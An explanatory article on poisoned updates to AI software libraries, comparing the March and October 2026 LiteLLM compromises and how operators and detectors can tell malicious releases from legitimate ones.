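# Telling poisoned library updates from legitimate ones in AI software, and why compromises are found late

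## How AI systems take in outside code, and where an update can be poisoned

A software supply chain attack reaches a program through components that its makers did not write. Nearly all software contains such components. Programmers publish reusable code in libraries, or packages, for others to build on, and a package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Systems built on large language models rely heavily on packages. Their code for calling a model, splitting documents or running tools mostly comes ready-made from a registry, a public service from which developers download packages. Python programmers use a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. By September 2024, npm alone held more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025).

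In a poisoned update, someone has put malicious code into a new version of a genuine, already trusted package. The operator (the person or organisation running the AI system) chose the package long ago, has used it without trouble, and has usually set a tool to fetch new versions as they appear.

Suppose a small company runs an assistant for its customers. Its developer wrote a few hundred lines of Python and named one dependency, an agent framework, which lets a language model plan steps and call tools. The framework depends on a model gateway, a library that sends requests to many model providers through one interface. LiteLLM is a widely used example. The gateway in turn depends on several dozen packages for tasks such as web requests and data validation. The gateway and these packages are transitive dependencies, meaning that another dependency brought them in, and the developer may never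 have read their names.

### From a commit to the operator's machine

A contributor proposes a change to the gateway in the project's source repository, which holds the code and its history. A maintainer, someone with permission to alter the project, reviews the change and accepts it as a commit. When enough commits accumulate, a maintainer marks one with a version number and starts the release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into something users can install. A build service fetches the source, downloads the tools and packages the build needs, and produces an artifact.

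For Python the artifact is usually a wheel, a zip archive that the installer only has to unpack. The alternative is a source distribution, which the user's machine must build. A single release can include many artifacts. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) counts seven builds of one LiteLLM version, for macOS, Linux and Windows. Many AI projects also publish a container image, a packed file system with the application and all its dependencies already installed. The pipeline may then sign the artifact, which lets others check cryptographically who vouched for it. It uploads the artifact to the registry with a credential that the registry accepts. The operator's installer, such as pip, Python's standard one, then finds, downloads and unpacks the new version.

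The operator trusts many people along this route. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists contributors and maintainers, administrators of the code host, build service and registry, and operators of the mirrors and caches that pass copies along. It also includes the workstations of maintainers and administrators, because anyone who controls a person's laptop can use that person's access. The operator also trusts the makers of every tool the pipeline runs. In March 2026 attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable origin to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's own pipeline.

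The threat model of SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software releases, applies recursively to dependencies. Each package that the gateway uses has its own contributors, build and upload, and so does each package that those depend on. Ladisa and colleagues conclude that the number of packages makes rigorous review impractical for any single consumer, who has to trust the wider community to notice an attack in time.

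### How new code arrives without a decision

Developers usually specify a range of versions for a dependency rather than one exact version. In npm's notation, ^1.2.0 accepts anything from 1.2.0 up to but excluding 2.0.0, while ~1.21.0 stops short of 1.22.0, and npm installs the newest release that fits. These ranges rely on semantic versioning, a convention in which publishers raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for new features and the first for a change that will break existing programs. The numbers are meant to indicate compatibility, but an attacker who controls a release can choose any number within the range. Ranges let a security fix reach every user without any of them having to act, but they also deliver a poisoned release in the same way and just as fast.

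Pinning a package means fixing its exact version, but this doesn't fix the versions of the package's own dependencies. Suppose the company's developer pins the framework at 2.4.0, and the framework's metadata asks for the gateway at "1.4.0 or later, below 2". On Monday the installer picks gateway 1.4.2. Overnight someone publishes 1.4.3, and on Tuesday a scheduled job rebuilds the company's container image with 1.4.3, although neither the company's files nor the framework has changed. In March, LiteLLM warned people whose agent frameworks or similar tools had pulled in its gateway this way, as an unpinned transitive dependency. Users of its official container image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies.

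Unpinned installation is common. PyPI's *Incident Report* compares downloads of the poisoned March versions with LiteLLM's normal weekly traffic and infers that about 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned and took the latest release each time. The figure is rough because it compares a few hours of downloads with a weekly average, but unpinned installation would still be common unless the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

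A lockfile closes the gap left by pinning only the framework. It records the exact version of every package in the application, including indirect dependencies, and ideally a hash of each artifact. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so altering a single byte produces a different value. PyPI considers hashes essential, so it does not count the output of "pip freeze", which many developers use as a lockfile, because it lists only names and versions. In the hash-checking mode described in pip's *Secure installs* documentation, pip by default refuses to install anything unless every package, including indirect dependencies, has a pinned version and a locally stored hash, because one unhashed package would be enough to let bad code in. pip also checks the hash that PyPI sends with a download, but only to catch corrupted transfers, since anyone able to replace the file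 on the server could also replace its hash.

Lockfiles have two limits. As He and colleagues point out, they protect only the application at the root, because a library's author cannot pass a lockfile on to the library's users. They also have to be regenerated sometimes, and when a developer does this, the version ranges apply again and the newest versions they allow enter the lockfile with their hashes. If a poisoned release is on the registry at that time, the lockfile will record the poisoned file and reproduce it exactly on every later install. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival gateway, advises copying hashes from PyPI's own pages. This is sound for a version the developer already has reason to trust, but it gives no reason to trust a new one.

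How much pinning helps is in dispute. The 17 security experts surveyed by Ladisa and colleagues placed it among the safeguards with the best ratio of usefulness to cost. But when He and colleagues simulated twelve months of npm installations, they found that pinning only direct dependencies did not reduce exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more dependencies, and could increase it. Of the GitHub repositories in their data, 26 per cent were that large. They attribute the result to the way npm resolves versions. npm can install several versions of the same package side by side, which pip does not do within one environment, so the threshold cannot be assumed to hold for Python. Pinning only direct dependencies is still insufficient in Python, because indirect dependencies can change, as the Tuesday rebuild illustrates.

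### When the code runs

A malicious package on disk does no harm until something executes it, which in Python can happen at several points.

Package code can first run during installation. A source distribution may run its own build code on the user's machine, and according to pip's documentation, pip runs arbitrary code from packages by default. An operator can choose to accept only wheels, which pip just unpacks, so the code inside them cannot run until later.

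For most packages, the code runs on import, when a program loads the package and Python executes the top-level statements in its files. If a program never loads the affected file, the malware never runs. In May 2026, attackers poisoned version 2.4.6 of the mistralai package with malicious code that ran on import. LiteLLM (2026) told its users they were safe because LiteLLM accesses Mistral's models without importing that package.

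Python also has ways to run code whenever the interpreter starts, before the user's program begins. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a proposal to change the mechanism, describes one that uses files ending in .pth, which packages may place in the directory where Python keeps installed packages. These files are meant to list more directories to search, but Python executes any line that begins with "import", and a package can put many statements on that line. Another way is a module named sitecustomize. According to Python's documentation, the interpreter tries to import it after processing the .pth files and continues without an error if it doesn't exist. Code in either file runs in every Python process in that environment, including those unrelated to the package. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the LiteLLM release poisoned in October 2026 used both. It also reports that LiteLLM told victims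 to delete the files from the command line before running pip, because pip is a Python program and would have triggered the malware again.

Python 3.15 introduces a replacement in which a package names a specific function to run at startup. According to Python's documentation, the old "import" lines will have no effect from version 3.18. Auditors will find the new form easier to read, but in the *PEP 829* discussion, Python's Steering Council asked for an explicit acknowledgement that a malicious package, once installed, can still run code at startup.

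Last, malicious code can sit inside a function and run only when the application calls that function. Installing and importing the package won't run the code, so a test that does only those two things will pass.

Accounts of an incident do not always distinguish these moments. PyPI's report says the March malware ran "on install". ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, relying on the security firm Endor Labs, says the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported one particular file, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. The distinction hardly matters for 1.82.8, because some Python process was bound to start soon after installation. It matters for 1.82.7 because, on ITPro's account, a machine with that version would have lost its secrets only if a program imported the file.

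### Four points of entry

An attacker can poison the gateway through its source repository, its build, its publishing credential or its maintainer. The route determines what an outsider could later find wrong. For each route, the table describes the source code, the artifact and the signature. The cases come from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*.

| Point of entry | Source code | Artifact | Signature | Case |
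|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Contains the malicious change | Matches the source | Valid | PHP: an attacker broke into the project's code server and inserted two commits |
| Build | Clean | Contains code that the source lacks | Valid, though the build record may name the wrong source | SolarWinds: an implant on the build platform altered each build |
| Publishing credential | Clean | Contains code that the source lacks | Missing or unfamiliar, if the project normally signs | Codecov: an attacker uploaded a file with leaked credentials |
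| Maintainer | Malicious or clean, as the maintainer prefers | Matches the source or departs from it | Valid | SushiSwap: a contractor with repository access pushed a malicious commit |

An attack through the repository has the widest reach because it also affects users who build from source, but it leaves the malicious lines visible in the public code. A build attack keeps them out of that code. Ladisa and colleagues note that this makes detection harder, especially in compiled languages, where the artifact contains machine instructions instead of readable text. Developers are also least aware of this route. Of the 134 developers Ladisa and colleagues surveyed, 64 per cent knew about it, compared with 90 per cent who knew about packages that are malicious from the beginning.

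An attacker with a stolen publishing credential bypasses both the repository and the pipeline. Early evidence suggested that this happened to LiteLLM in March, in which case reading the code on GitHub would have revealed nothing. As the signature column shows, a missing signature may expose such a release, but only if the project routinely signs its releases, because otherwise nobody would notice the absence. The October release belongs in the build row because LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published it, while the official source on GitHub stayed clean. Help Net Security did find one visible discrepancy, a build record that gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" when the real project is "BerriAI/litellm".

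A malicious maintainer is the hardest case, because nothing has been forged or stolen. Ladisa and colleagues exclude insiders from their attacker model, but they describe how an outsider can become one. Open-source projects promote contributors, some of them anonymous, based on a record of good work. In another of SLSA's cases, event-stream, an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version of it without changing the public source. Comparing the published package with its source would have exposed that attack, but it would not expose a maintainer who commits malicious code openly and counts on nobody reading it.

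### Lookalike packages

Most malware on registries arrives in new packages rather than in updates to existing ones. This is the pattern on PyPI, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and many of the malicious packages there imitate the name of a popular one. Ladisa and colleagues cite "dajngo" for "django" and "request" for "requests". The method is easy because the attacker needs no access to the real project, but it depends on someone mistyping or misremembering a name.

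An operator can guard against lookalike packages by checking the name once, when first adding a package, and by distrusting packages with no history. Neither precaution stops a poisoned update, which has the right name and the real project's history, so the victim makes no mistake in installing it.

### What an operator can observe when an update arrives

When gateway 1.4.3 appears, the operator can look at its version number and release date, the release notes, the changes in the source code, the contents and hash of the artifact, any signature or build record, and the package's behaviour on a test machine. The question is which of these would look different if the release were poisoned. In terms of probability, an observation multiplies the odds that a release is poisoned by the ratio

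P(observation | poisoned) / P(observation | legitimate)

and an observation equally likely in both cases, with a ratio of one, is worth nothing, however carefully the operator makes it.

Several familiar checks do little to distinguish a poisoned update from a legitimate one. Both have a new version number and a new hash, since any change to a package changes its hash. A hash can show that today's file is the one somebody examined last week, but nobody has examined a new update yet. A valid signature makes a stolen upload credential less likely but does little to rule out a corrupted build or a dishonest maintainer. A mismatch between artifact and source is more telling, but honest builds also add generated and compiled files, so the operator has to know which differences are normal for the project. A startup file in a package that never had one is stronger evidence still, though Warsaw grants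 that such files have legitimate uses.

What an update does when it runs can be the most direct evidence that it is poisoned. The March malware sent what it stole to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to the project, and a log of outgoing connections would have included it. But the address looked enough like the real one that a hurried reader could have missed it. The connection also appears in the log only if the malicious code runs during the test, and if the test machine holds real credentials, they may be stolen before anyone reads the log.

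## Two poisoned LiteLLM releases compared

Attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in 2026, by different routes. On March 24 they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI with a stolen publishing credential. On October 21 they made the project's own release pipeline produce version 1.107.0. Both attacks used the same package and registry and aimed to steal credentials, so the route explains most of the difference in what an outsider could have seen. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it is a gateway that holds an organisation's keys to many model providers, often on a machine that also has cloud and database credentials.

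### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. On March 19, a group known as TeamPCP used a Trivy service account, aqua-bot, to publish a malicious release of the scanner, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Many projects run Trivy through a ready-made GitHub component and choose its version by a tag, a readable label for a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough rights over a repository can move a tag to different code. The attackers moved 75 of the component's 76 tags, so a project that had specified an old, safe version would get the malicious one on its next run.

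LiteLLM's pipeline fetched the Trivy scanner without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every pipeline step, from testing to publishing, shared one environment on the build service CircleCI. The credentials for PyPI and the container registries were stored there as long-lived variables, which any program running in that environment could read. Trivy could therefore read the publishing token, even though it had no need to publish anything.

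Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI* reports that LiteLLM's accounts had two-factor login, but this did not prevent the upload because a token lets automated programs publish without a person logging in. An upload made with a maintainer's token looks from outside like an upload by the maintainer, which probably explains why early accounts described a hijacked maintainer. Callum McMahon, the researcher who found the malware, thought the author "very likely fully compromised", and LiteLLM also suspected the maintainer's PyPI account in its first notice. PyPI's later report describes an exposed token instead, but both descriptions fit the same event.

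Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later, according to *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). Neither had a tag or a release on GitHub. PyPI traces a poisoned release of telnyx, another popular Python package, to the same Trivy compromise.

### What LiteLLM changed before October

LiteLLM's maintainers stopped publishing releases, replaced their keys and deleted about 6,000 old branches from the repository. They brought in the security firm Veria Labs and Google's incident-response team, Mandiant. On March 30 they published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline.

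The rebuilt release process addressed each of the March failures. Dholakia and Jaff planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. They replaced the stored PyPI token with trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts only short-lived credentials issued to a named release pipeline. They also pinned the versions of the GitHub components they used and began to sign container images. IT-Administrator adds that releases now ran through a private repository, nobody could move Docker tags any more, and only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish.

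Dholakia and Jaff also listed what signing was meant to guard against: releases published with stolen credentials, files altered on a registry, and tags moved after a release. In all three, the attacker works outside the pipeline and tries to pass off a file as its product, whereas the October attacker worked inside the pipeline.

### October: the project's own pipeline

The compromise traces back to May 27, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key for one deployment of LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to LiteLLM's October 23 root-cause analysis, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform.

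The platform held a GitHub token so that it could propose code changes. A separate account that could only propose changes would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of the whole GitHub organisation. This gave the attacker owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then pushed commits that started automated workflows written to leak secrets, and obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights.

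One safeguard from March remained, the approval from the laptop-bound account, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week. IT-Administrator reports that the company temporarily widened release rights because it wanted two engineers to be able to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. Under the new rule, any two engineers could release a version, with one triggering the release and the other approving it. GitHub could check only for two accounts, not two people, so the attacker was able to trigger the release with one stolen token and approve it with another.

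The release came eleven days after the owner's token was stolen, and the relaxed rule took effect just before it. The attacker may have been waiting for such an opening, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. It is also unclear whether the old rule would have stopped the release, because the owner's token could switch off branch protection, the setting that blocks unreviewed changes, and an owner can often change approval rules too.

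With branch protection off, the attacker overwrote the release workflow so that it fetched its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, the lookalike repository with one extra hyphen. The rest of the pipeline then ran as usual on that code.

### The first explanation and its correction

In its incident updates on the day of the attack, LiteLLM gave a different explanation of how the attack began. The company had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal LiteLLM deployment that was reachable from the internet, and suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability. The coding tool Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and LiteLLM can log responses. According to these updates, the attacker read the engineers' tokens from those logs.

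Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this version. Two days later LiteLLM (2026) wrote that some of its statements had proved inaccurate or incomplete. It kept the original post as a record and made the new analysis the authoritative one. Both versions include stolen GitHub tokens, but they point to different defences. An operator who read only the first would look at patching and at what its logs contain. The corrected version points to an exposed key that nobody revoked and a token with far more access than its job needed.

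Some details still rest on the first day's reporting, including the claim that the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs. There is stronger evidence for the lookalike repository, because its name also appears in the container image's build record.

### Changes after October

LiteLLM began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services, and on October 23 it replaced the key it used to sign container images. On November 15, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, it began signing releases without a stored key, which leaves no long-lived signing key to steal. This change would probably not have stopped the October release, because the attacker had the real pipeline sign it. Revoking exposed keys and limiting each token to its task would have addressed the cause more directly.

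LiteLLM also announced a new release schedule on November 2, including a trial of a long-term support version, and reported on November 23 that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped to harden the software. On November 12, it opened a private registry. The stated purpose is to deliver fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities privately first, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public patch into an attack before users upgrade (LiteLLM, 2026). That has little to do with poisoned releases, but customers who already used the company's private enterprise release did escape the October malware.

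### What the malware did

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in both March versions the attackers hid their code in proxy_server.py, the file that runs LiteLLM as a gateway server. An application that used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models might never load that file. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file, litellm_init.pth, so the attack did not depend on how the application used LiteLLM.

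The March malware worked in three stages, according to the security firm Endor Labs. It first collected SSH keys, cloud tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the files where developers keep passwords. It then tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, by placing a container with high privileges on each machine. Finally, it installed a background service that repeatedly checked for more programs to run, so removing the LiteLLM package would not have cleaned an infected machine.

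The October malware relied on Python's startup mechanisms. It left LiteLLM's own code unchanged, and the application kept working. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) lists the three added files as cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py.

The later release also searched more widely than the earlier one is known to have done. Besides cloud and developer credentials, it looked for browser logins and cookies, command histories, and the login files of the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also queried the database where a LiteLLM gateway stores its keys to model providers. Researchers caution that this query proves the attackers' intent but not that they succeeded against any particular deployment.

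The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to an address on litellm.dev ending in "healthcheck", a common name for routine status requests. As in March, the attackers used a domain that looked like the project's own. A separate program checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of more code to download. The security firm Socket found that file empty on October 21, but the attackers could have filled it later.

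### Who noticed first

A programming mistake exposed the March malware. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that McMahon, who worked at FutureSearch, was using the code editor Cursor when the package crashed. His machine had run out of memory soon after Python started. He traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM and found litellm_init.pth, a 34,628-byte file whose contents the attackers had encoded twice to make them unreadable at a glance.

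Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains the mistake. When Python started, it ran the startup file, and the malicious code launched a second Python process to do its work. The second process also ran the startup file and launched a third, and so on until no memory was left. This is called a fork bomb, and it was unintended. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so it should not have had this fault.

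McMahon published his findings, and within the hour they had spread to Reddit and Hacker News. He is the first person known to have discovered the compromise, but he may not have been the first to alert PyPI, which received 13 user reports and does not name the people who sent them. Someone flooded the GitHub discussion with AI-generated comments such as "Thanks, that helped!", which buried the real updates.

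The crash very likely exposed the malware some hours sooner, and thousands more machines would have installed it in that time. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* goes further than the evidence in arguing that, without the crash, nobody would have noticed and the attackers would still be collecting secrets. Researchers were already tracking TeamPCP after the Trivy attack. Boost Security describes how one of them, Rami McCarthy, identified LiteLLM from a clue that the next target had more than 35,000 stars on GitHub, though it is uncertain whether he would have done so without McMahon's disclosure.

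TecnoAndroid reports that several application-security firms spotted the October attack, by contrast, within six minutes of publication. It does not name the firms, and it is the only source for the figure. If the figure is right, the firms were almost certainly scanning new uploads automatically, because six minutes leaves little time for a person to install the package, notice something odd and investigate. PyPI confirms that it works with outside researchers who regularly scan the registry.

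The October malware may also have avoided the March mistake. LiteLLM's cleanup instructions, as IT-Administrator gives them, mention a lock file belonging to the background process. Programs commonly use such a file to make sure only one copy runs. That would have prevented the crash, which was the only symptom that had alerted an ordinary user to the March release.

### How long each release was available

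The March times come from PyPI. The October times come from LiteLLM and the security firm Wiz, except for the six-minute figure, which TecnoAndroid reports.

| | LiteLLM, March | Telnyx, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to first warning | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min | Within 6 min |
| First warning to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min | About 1 h 35 min (inferred) |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 41 min to 1 h 44 min |

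Quarantine means PyPI blocks installation of a package while its administrators investigate. The first row counts slightly different events as warnings. For March, it uses reports that reached PyPI. For October, the six minutes is how long security firms took to notice the malware, and they may have told PyPI later. Even so, much faster detection in October shortened the exposure by less than an hour, because most of the exposure came after detection.

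Automatic quarantine did not make the response to the Telnyx release quick either. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, and reports with enough combined weight trigger a quarantine without an administrator's action. PyPI stopped the Telnyx release this way almost two hours after the first report, presumably because enough trusted reporters had to look at it first.

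LiteLLM wrote in its notice that the March packages were live "for about 40 minutes" before PyPI quarantined them, and Dholakia and Jaff repeat the figure. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. Forty minutes after the upload was 11:19 UTC, but on PyPI's timeline the first report arrived at 11:58. PyPI's timeline deserves more trust because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. The number of downloads also supports it, as the calculation below shows. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its figure, since it told everyone who had installed an unpinned version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to assume that they might be affected. The packages were gone from PyPI by 16:00.

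### How many installs each release reached

People and machines downloaded the March versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned rests on this number and compares two rates. The first is the rate at which the poisoned versions went out:

119,000 downloads / 152 minutes ≈ 783 per minute

The second is the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI puts normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, and a week has 10,080 minutes, which gives about 1,500 to 2,000 per minute. PyPI uses a value of about 1,700:

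783 / 1,700 ≈ 46 per cent

The share is 53 per cent at the lower end of the weekly range and 39 per cent at the upper end, which PyPI gives as a rounded range. An install that specified an exact older version could not have received the poisoned one, so the share that did receive it approximates the share that takes the newest version available. "Unpinned" installs here include those that specified a version range that allowed the new release.

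The same arithmetic is evidence against the 40-minute window. If all 119,000 downloads had happened in 40 minutes, the poisoned versions alone would have been downloaded nearly 3,000 times per minute, about 75 per cent above LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions combined.

Several things could make the estimate too high. March 24 was a Tuesday, and the window covered working hours in Europe, whereas the weekly average includes nights and weekends. If the true download rate at that hour was 2,500 per minute, the unpinned share falls to 31 per cent. Mirrors and security scanners also fetch every new release without running it, and some machines may have downloaded both bad versions. The estimate could also be too low, because some users must have stopped installing LiteLLM or pinned an older version after McMahon's disclosure, which lowered the count in the last hour. None of these effects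 has been measured, but an unpinned share between a quarter and a half seems safe to assume.

Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. An automated test job may install the same package dozens of times a day, each time on a new temporary machine. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeated a claim that as many as 500,000 people might have downloaded the March update. PyPI counted less than a quarter that many downloads, and the number of people must be smaller still.

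Wiz puts PyPI downloads of the poisoned October version at about 49,000, The Vanguard USA reports, or 485 per minute over 101 minutes. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic by then at about 23 million downloads a week, or 2,280 per minute. The poisoned version's download rate was therefore about 21 per cent of normal traffic, less than half the share in March. More users may have pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, or set their installers to refuse very new releases. But the two counts come from different sources, and Wiz's relies on ClickPy, a public download database, so different counting methods may explain part of the fall.

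The October figure also excludes container images. Pinned dependencies had kept the official image safe in March, but in October the attackers' release replaced the image itself. On Docker Hub, the main public registry for images, four tags pointed to the poisoned build from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, 50 minutes longer than the malware stayed on PyPI. The tags included "latest" and "main-stable", which many operators use to get the current version automatically. If the six-minute figure is right, the bad images appeared about a minute after the first security firms recognised the malware on PyPI.

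These operators also had more trouble finding out whether they were affected. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that a deployment file that asks for "latest" does not record which image started. An operator has to match the launch history against the exact identifiers of the bad images.

### What each check would have shown

The table compares both attacks on five checks that an outsider could have made on the day. Entries marked as inferred are based on what is known about the attack's route, not on a published report of someone making the check at the time.

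| Check | March (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) | October (1.107.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching source tag | Missing: a warning | Present, with clean code: no warning |
| Expected publisher | A genuine project token: no warning (inferred) | The project's own pipeline: no warning (inferred) |
| Valid signature | None, but LiteLLM did not yet sign its releases routinely: no warning (inferred) | Present and valid: no warning (validity inferred) |
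| Artifact against source | Code that the repository lacked: a warning | Startup files that the official source lacked: a warning |
| New startup files | None in 1.82.7; one in 1.82.8: a warning for the second version only | Yes: a warning |

The missing tag was strong evidence of a poisoned release in March. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with its repository and found a matching commit for each, so a release with no counterpart on GitHub was unusual for the project. In October the same check would have wrongly reassured the operator, because the tag existed and the code under it was harmless. An audit of the repository alone could have passed a release that stole credentials.

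LiteLLM's improvements after March changed the second and third rows, but neither became a warning sign. If the attackers had again uploaded directly with a stolen token, the missing signature and unfamiliar publisher would now have stood out. Instead, they used the pipeline, which supplied a signature and the familiar publisher. The build record still showed a name with an extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook, but a program that compared it with the correct name would have caught it at once.

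Comparing the artifact with the source is the only check in the table that gives a warning for all three poisoned versions, but it depends on choosing the right source. Comparing the October package with the repository named in its build record would presumably have shown a match. The comparison had also become harder since March, because LiteLLM started moving parts of its code to Rust, a compiled language, in June. By October, even a legitimate package would contain compiled parts that nobody can check against the source by reading.

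Looking for new startup files takes much less work. An operator can list the names of the files in a wheel without running any of them, and compare the list with the previous version's. This would have flagged 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 but not 1.82.7, where the attackers put their code in a file that every recent version of LiteLLM already contained. Finding that code required looking at the file's contents.

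## Inspecting an update for malicious code

Reading a file's contents may not show whether it is malicious, because the ordinary code of an AI library does most of what malware does. A model gateway reads API keys from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program, and sends those keys over the network with every request. An agent framework starts other programs, and some frameworks execute code that a model has just written. Libraries for numerical work ship compiled files. Malware that steals credentials reads the same variables, opens the same kind of connection and starts the same kind of process. The difference is where the keys go and whether the operator agreed to send them there.

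*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between capability (what an instruction makes possible) and intent (the purpose it serves). *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, illustrates the gap with two Python packages. The harmless one, gen_wrappers, fetches an image from a server on the user's own machine and converts it to base64, a common way of writing any data as letters and digits. The malicious one, gmgeoip, reads the machine's list of user accounts, converts it to base64 and sends it to an outside address. Three widely used scanners flagged the harmless package as malicious, mainly because they treat certain links as suspicious wherever they occur.

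A person can usually tell a poisoned update from a legitimate one, but slowly. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, labelled the malicious statements in 370 malicious Python packages by hand, which took 75 to 120 minutes per package in a pilot. The packages averaged about 245 lines, about 17 of them malicious. Deciding whether a package is malicious takes less time than labelling every statement, but these packages were very small. A genuine AI library can be hundreds of times larger, and an attacker needs no more malicious lines to poison it.

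### Comparing a version with the one before

An operator who already runs gateway 1.4.2 can set aside everything that 1.4.3 has in common with it. Besides new and changed files, a program can list capabilities, meaning the kinds of sensitive operation that the code can perform, such as opening connections, starting processes or running text as code. If C(v) stands for the set of capabilities in version v, the set to look at is

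C(1.4.3) \ C(1.4.2)

which contains whatever the new version can do and the old one could not. The registry's records may show further changes: a new dependency, a new install script, or a publisher who has never released this package before.

A capability that an update adds is better evidence of poisoning than one the package already had. Every release of a gateway opens network connections, so finding one barely changes the odds that the release is poisoned. A first network connection in a package that only validates dates raises those odds, because few legitimate updates would add one, while an attacker who wants to send out stolen data needs a channel like this.

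Garrett, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) built on this idea in *Detecting Suspicious Package Updates*. They described each npm update by features an attacker would be likely to introduce, then used anomaly detection to flag unusual updates. This left fewer updates for a person to review and still flagged a confirmed attack. They did not expect the method to be a complete solution on its own.

Froh and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages*, analysed code with CodeQL, a tool for querying a program's structure and tracing data through it, and focused on what an update had changed. Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, enforced a package's old limits instead of searching for violations. They observed that many npm packages only perform simple computations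 and need neither the network nor the file system. Their system gives each package only the permissions it needs and blocks the rest while the application runs, so a poisoned update to a date parser could not open a connection even if nobody had spotted the change.

Comparing an update with the previous version is least useful for the packages that attackers most want to compromise, such as gateways. A gateway can already read keys, use the network and start processes, so a poisoned version may add no new capability. The operator then has to compare finer details, such as which addresses the code contacts and which data it sends to each. A new address is weak evidence, because a gateway's developers add one whenever they support another model provider. Large releases also produce long lists of changes, and for a compiled file the comparison may show only that the bytes differ. Because each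 release is compared only with the one before it, an attacker who introduces a capability in one release and misuses it several releases later may never produce a suspicious difference.

### How automated detectors reach a verdict

Static rules require the least computation of any automated inspection method. The scanner reads the package's files without running them. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, looks for patterns its developers wrote. It also uses taint analysis, which follows a value through the code from a sensitive source, such as a password file, to an outlet, such as a network request. It lists each suspicious line with the name of the rule it matched. In the npm tests by Guo and colleagues, GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package.

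Rules typically raise false alarms on code that has a dangerous capability but an innocent purpose. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) found that GuardDog flagged packages for starting a compiler or checking which processor the system had. Rules also miss malicious code that no rule covers. GuardDog caught only 7 per cent of the malicious npm packages that build code while running and then execute it. Two of its 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious links, accounted for more than 90 per cent of its detections. Only the other 20 rules, which seldom trigger, could catch a poisoned update that uses neither.

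A sandbox is an isolated machine on which the inspector installs the package, imports it and perhaps calls some of its functions. Monitoring software records the files it opens, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts, and then a person reviews the record or software checks it against a set of rules. This avoids the problem of unreadable code, because compiled or disguised code still has to go through the operating system to open a connection. But the record covers only the code that ran. A gateway with no API key and no requests to forward will do very little in a test, and malicious code can be written to run only under conditions that the sandbox does not meet. False alarms are also common, for the same reason as with rules. Packj, the one sandbox tool in the npm comparison, flagged well over half of the harmless packages.

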